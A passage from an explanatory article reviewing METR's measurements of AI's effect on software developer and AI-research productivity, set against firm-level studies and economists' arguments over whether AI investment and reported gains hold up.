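METR used the distinction in a survey, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026). Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and others about speed and value. One value question was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, an employer would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to the three value questions were between 1.4x and 2x, while the median speed gain was 3x. METR had expected the speed gain to be larger than the gain in value.

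These are still self-reports, and the sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported lower value gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the 2025 study had been. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

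The respondents' recollections are another reason for doubt. They estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was running. The developers in that trial believed AI had sped them up by a similar factor, 1.25x, but it had actually slowed them down. The survey covered other people and other kinds of work, so its estimate could still be right, but METR could not check it as it had checked the developers' estimate.

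### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

One way to investigate whether AI is speeding up AI research, METR's underlying question, is to look at an AI company's output. Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

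In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR instead examined how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

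This is closer to what METR wants to know than the time a programmer takes to fix a bug, but there is no comparison group, because METR cannot observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The 80% is therefore a judgement made after considering other causes. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. However, other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4x.

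Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

The estimate applies only to tasks with clear specifications. AP (2026) left out this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Even if the estimate covered all tasks, it would not show that each researcher had become twice as productive, because the pace of progress also depends on computing power and on how well people and AI use it.

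### Comparing two AI models

On 30 November 2026 METR returned to randomised experiments with a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, who had also worked on the February update. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing AI model further, run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

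This design avoids the main problems of the second study. Nobody has to work without AI, so even the keenest AI users have little reason to refuse to take part, and nobody can hold back the tasks where AI would help most. The researchers also measure what people achieve in a given amount of working time, so they do not have to divide that time among several unrelated jobs.

But the pilot cannot measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the early-2025 tools slowed the developers in the first trial, the figure would be only about 1.5. The pilot's 1.8x result is compatible with both. Repeating the comparison with each new model could show how quickly AI's usefulness is growing, but not how useful it was at the start.

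The pilot also has only one task, which is easy to score, and a model's advantage on it may not carry over to work that depends more on judgement or knowledge of a particular project. Because the pilot randomises people rather than tasks, a difference in skill between the two groups can affect the result.

The missing baseline could come from tasks that people completed and timed before they had AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends giving such tasks to engineers who now use AI, and suggests METR's time-horizon tasks as a good source. Researchers would have to make sure that the solutions were not in the models' training data, and use engineers who had not already done the tasks.

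## The study in arguments about AI's economic effects

METR published the 2025 study when investors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars expecting AI to make workers much more productive. Many people thought AI was already better at programming than at any other job, so the slowdown the study found among developers seemed to count against that expectation. Commentators used the result to argue that the spending might not pay off and that reported gains from AI could not be trusted. The study also bears on whether AI is speeding up AI research, the question METR had in mind when it ran the trial.

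### Whether AI investment is paying off

Reuters linked the result to investment in coding tools on the day the study was released. Rogé Karma went much further that September, arguing in The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) that the entire US economy was "propped up by the promise of productivity gains" that seemed far off. Karma warned against treating any one experiment as conclusive, but reported that many AI experts considered METR's the best available.

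Rogelberg wrote in Fortune that the results "contradict lofty promises" about AI, including a forecast that it would add 15% to US GDP by 2035. The January 2026 version of the story also cites an MIT report's finding that only 5% of 300 corporate AI projects had quickly increased revenue. Two days after that version appeared, Bizz Buzz's *Does AI make coders faster?* (2026) presented the six-month-old result as "a new study".

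A trial of early-2025 tools cannot contradict a forecast for 2035, and its authors expressly declined to predict how later tools would perform. Rogelberg acknowledges this further down, but also says the study was meant to "pump the brakes" on AI adoption, which was not METR's stated aim.

The trial is also poor evidence on whether investors will get their money back, because that depends on what customers will pay. Most of the participants kept using Cursor afterwards, and McKenzie pointed out in his interview with Becker that Cursor's revenue had grown about as fast as any product's in the history of computing. A tool that people enjoy can make money without making them faster. The study supports a narrower warning to investors, that popularity and enthusiastic users are weak evidence of higher productivity.

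Economists who expect large gains can accept all of these findings and still argue that it is too early to judge. Chad Syverson, of the University of Chicago, set out the reasoning in August 2026. Firms that adopt a technology as widely useful as electricity or computers first have to train staff and reorganise their work. National accounts include the cost of this effort but not the lasting asset it creates, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the asset helps produce output, but statisticians still don't count it as an input, so measured productivity rises above its true level. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Syverson and two colleagues found that the period of understated productivity could last well over a decade for other technologies.

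The J-curve explains how AI could be useful despite weak national figures, but not why METR found a slowdown. METR timed the tasks directly, so accounting conventions could not have hidden a gain. The developers might have become faster with practice, as Willison argued, but that is a separate claim. The J-curve is also hard to test as a defence of AI spending, because disappointing figures could continue for years whether or not the gains were coming.

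### Whether reported gains can be trusted

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026, the economist Alex Imas used the study to question an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The bank had calculated that generative AI might have raised US labour productivity by as much as 1.1% to 1.3% since the release of ChatGPT. It relied on workers' own estimates of the time they had saved. Imas warned that these could be far too high, because METR had found a gap between the time developers thought AI had saved them and the measured result.

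The trial supports this use better than any other. If 16 skilled professionals who kept records of their time could get even the direction of the effect wrong, surveys of ordinary workers need to be checked against other evidence. But the trial cannot be used to correct such surveys. METR's developers took about 1.5 times as long as they believed they had. In one national survey that Imas describes, people who used AI said it saved them 5% to 6% of their working hours. If they were wrong by the same factor, AI would make their work take about 40% longer, which is very hard to believe.

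Many reported gains do not depend on self-reports. Imas describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages. According to the firm's records, the agents resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour with the assistant, and the less experienced ones gained twice as much. METR's finding about self-reports is therefore no reason to doubt this result.

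### Why earlier trials found gains

Two earlier studies of AI coding tools also measured what programmers did and found large gains. In 2023 Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server and found that those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, finished 56% faster. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that developers with Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging.

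| | Peng and colleagues | Cui and colleagues | METR's 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Programmers given an identical assignment | Nearly 5,000 company employees | 16 long-standing contributors |
| Work | One small program, written from scratch | Their ordinary jobs | Chosen tasks in large, old projects |
| Main tool | Copilot autocomplete | Copilot autocomplete | Cursor with Claude |
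| Measure | Time to finish | Pull requests completed | Time per task |
| A 100-minute task with AI | 44 minutes | 79 minutes, if pull requests stayed the same size | 119 minutes |

Peng's assignment suited AI well because it was a common kind of program that didn't require years of unwritten knowledge about an existing project. Cui's trials were closer to normal employment and far larger than METR's, but they counted pull requests, and that count, unlike METR's measure, can rise because people divide their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues also found that a smaller share of software builds succeeded with AI, which suggests more trial and error.

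Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experienced workers less. Junior developers gained most in Cui's trials, but Imas also lists a trial at Google in which AI cut time per task by 21% and the more experienced developers benefited more. In Rogelberg's story, the economist Anders Humlum suggests, based on METR's result, that skilled workers might do better to keep their existing methods for their main tasks.

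How much AI helps may depend more on the age of the code than on the programmer's seniority. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. After developers started using AI, they produced 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the researchers could not distinguish the smaller increase from no change. They found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause, but the pattern fits METR's view that large, long-lived projects contributed to the slowdown.

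### From a developer's task to a firm's output

Even a reliable measurement of time per task does not show how much economic output changes. Coding is only part of a programmer's job. If it takes up 40% of the week and AI halves that time, the same week's work takes 80% as long, and the programmer can do at most 25% more. The programmer may also take some of the saved time as leisure. Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard suggested this as a reason why AI chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours in Denmark two years after ChatGPT appeared.

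The code then has to pass review and reach users. Three studies from 2026 looked for where gains disappear. None randomised the use of AI, so their estimates are less reliable than a trial's, but they cover far more people than METR could.

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests. Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%, with most of the gain coming as developers used it more. Two other methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

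The typical pull request became larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting up their work. However, pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. AI review bots took over much of the checking. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring but only a rough test of quality.

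In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied a much larger sample of 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of work items that firms completed did not rise significantly. The estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%, which is evidence that much of the extra code did not lead to more finished work, though a smaller increase is still possible.

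*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool, up to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits, or saved sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users install. More new apps appeared in several of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

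Demirer and colleagues explain the losses with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human work such as review. If the two inputs have equal weight, output at the next stage is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

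In this example, code, human effort and output all start at 1. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by 26%. The equal weights on code and human effort are only an illustration, but they show why better code generation alone may soon stop helping. AI that could also take over reviewing and releasing software would raise the limit.

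METR's timings left out the work of the colleagues who reviewed each change. A future trial that measured time the same way could therefore show a speed-up even if the project as a whole gained less, or nothing.

### From firms to national productivity

Economists often estimate the effect on a whole economy with a rule known as Hulten's theorem:

national productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

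Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist whom both Karma and Rogelberg quote, estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks. He took an average labour saving of 27% from two earlier studies. Since labour makes up a little over half of costs, the overall saving on those tasks is about 14%, and 4.6% of that is roughly 0.66%. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that this was his upper estimate for a full ten years. The same review cites a less pessimistic projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, that AI could affect 10% of current US GDP in the short run and 15% over two decades.

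METR's slowdown cannot simply replace the 27% in this calculation, because it was measured in a narrow part of one occupation and firms can stop using a tool where it wastes time. The forecasts differ mainly over how much work AI will eventually be able to do and how quickly firms will adopt it, and the trial did not measure either.

National statistics had become more favourable to the optimists by early 2026. Imas reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, one of Syverson's co-authors on the J-curve, had calculated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. The economist Jason Furman, who had doubted that AI was visible in such data, came to agree with Brynjolfsson in March 2026. Syverson was more cautious in August, noting that growth had picked up in mid-2022, when AI spending was still small, and that industries using more AI had not clearly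 improved by more than chance would explain. AI may have contributed later even if it did not start the acceleration.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Becker told McKenzie that AI companies have an economic reason to automate programming early, because they both sell coding tools and use them to build their next models. He treated his own trial only as a reason to distrust researchers' self-reports, not as evidence about how fast AI research was going.

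The trial does not rule out that AI was speeding up research. Researchers at AI companies may work on newer code and use models unavailable to the public, both of which could make AI more useful to them. But they also depend on computing power and experimental results. If these are as hard to replace as human reviewers are in Demirer's model, much faster coding would produce only modestly faster research.

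People who expect a large acceleration now have more direct evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The assessment has serious limits, but Becker's study of open-source programmers in early 2025 does little to weaken it.

### Becker on jobs and the productivity paradox

In the same August 2025 interview, Becker said his sense from the national data was that AI had not reduced employment in software engineering. He thought it made engineers more productive "in general", though perhaps not in the setting he had studied, and that even junior engineers could use it to produce more valuable work. McKenzie compared AI to compilers, which spared people from writing machine code by hand. Compilers made programmers more productive, and demand for programmers grew. Becker agreed, but added that this was consistent with extremely fast progress in AI.

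Later evidence mostly supports him on total employment. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on total employment at firms that adopted AI agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. The effect on junior workers is less certain. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 15% to 16% relative to other workers. In August 2026 they put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread job losses.

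On 16 March 2026 Becker gave a seminar called *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (2026) at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. In his abstract, he used the term "productivity paradox" for the contrast between the slowdown and AI agents' success on benchmark tasks lasting several hours. He proposed to explain it by looking at bottlenecks in how people use AI.

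This paradox comes partly from comparing different dates, since models reached time horizons of several hours only after the trial. The abstract does not mention the second study, which METR had reported three weeks earlier. The paradox is stronger in the firm-level studies, which find a large gap between code and finished software even with newer tools.

### Whether commentators revised their claims

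METR's February 2026 update gave commentators no reliable new figure to replace the 19% slowdown, but they could stop presenting the slowdown as a description of current tools. Philipp Dubach eventually did. His article *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026), published eight days after the update, originally listed the slowdown as its first key point. By October he had moved the result down the list, dated it to early 2025, and added that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish current gains. He kept the title, although the later data are too unreliable to show that productivity has not moved.

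Other accounts changed less. The Fortune story was still online in November 2026 and did not mention the second study. Imas changed his view of the national statistics in March 2026, but his list of studies still included only METR's first trial, which he noted had a small sample. Demirer and colleagues, in May, and He and colleagues, in July, also cited the 19% figure when reviewing earlier research. That is reasonable as a record of what METR found, but Demirer and colleagues present it as evidence on "more recent agentic tools". The developers in METR's trial had used the tools of early 2025, while Demirer and colleagues' own data run into 2026.
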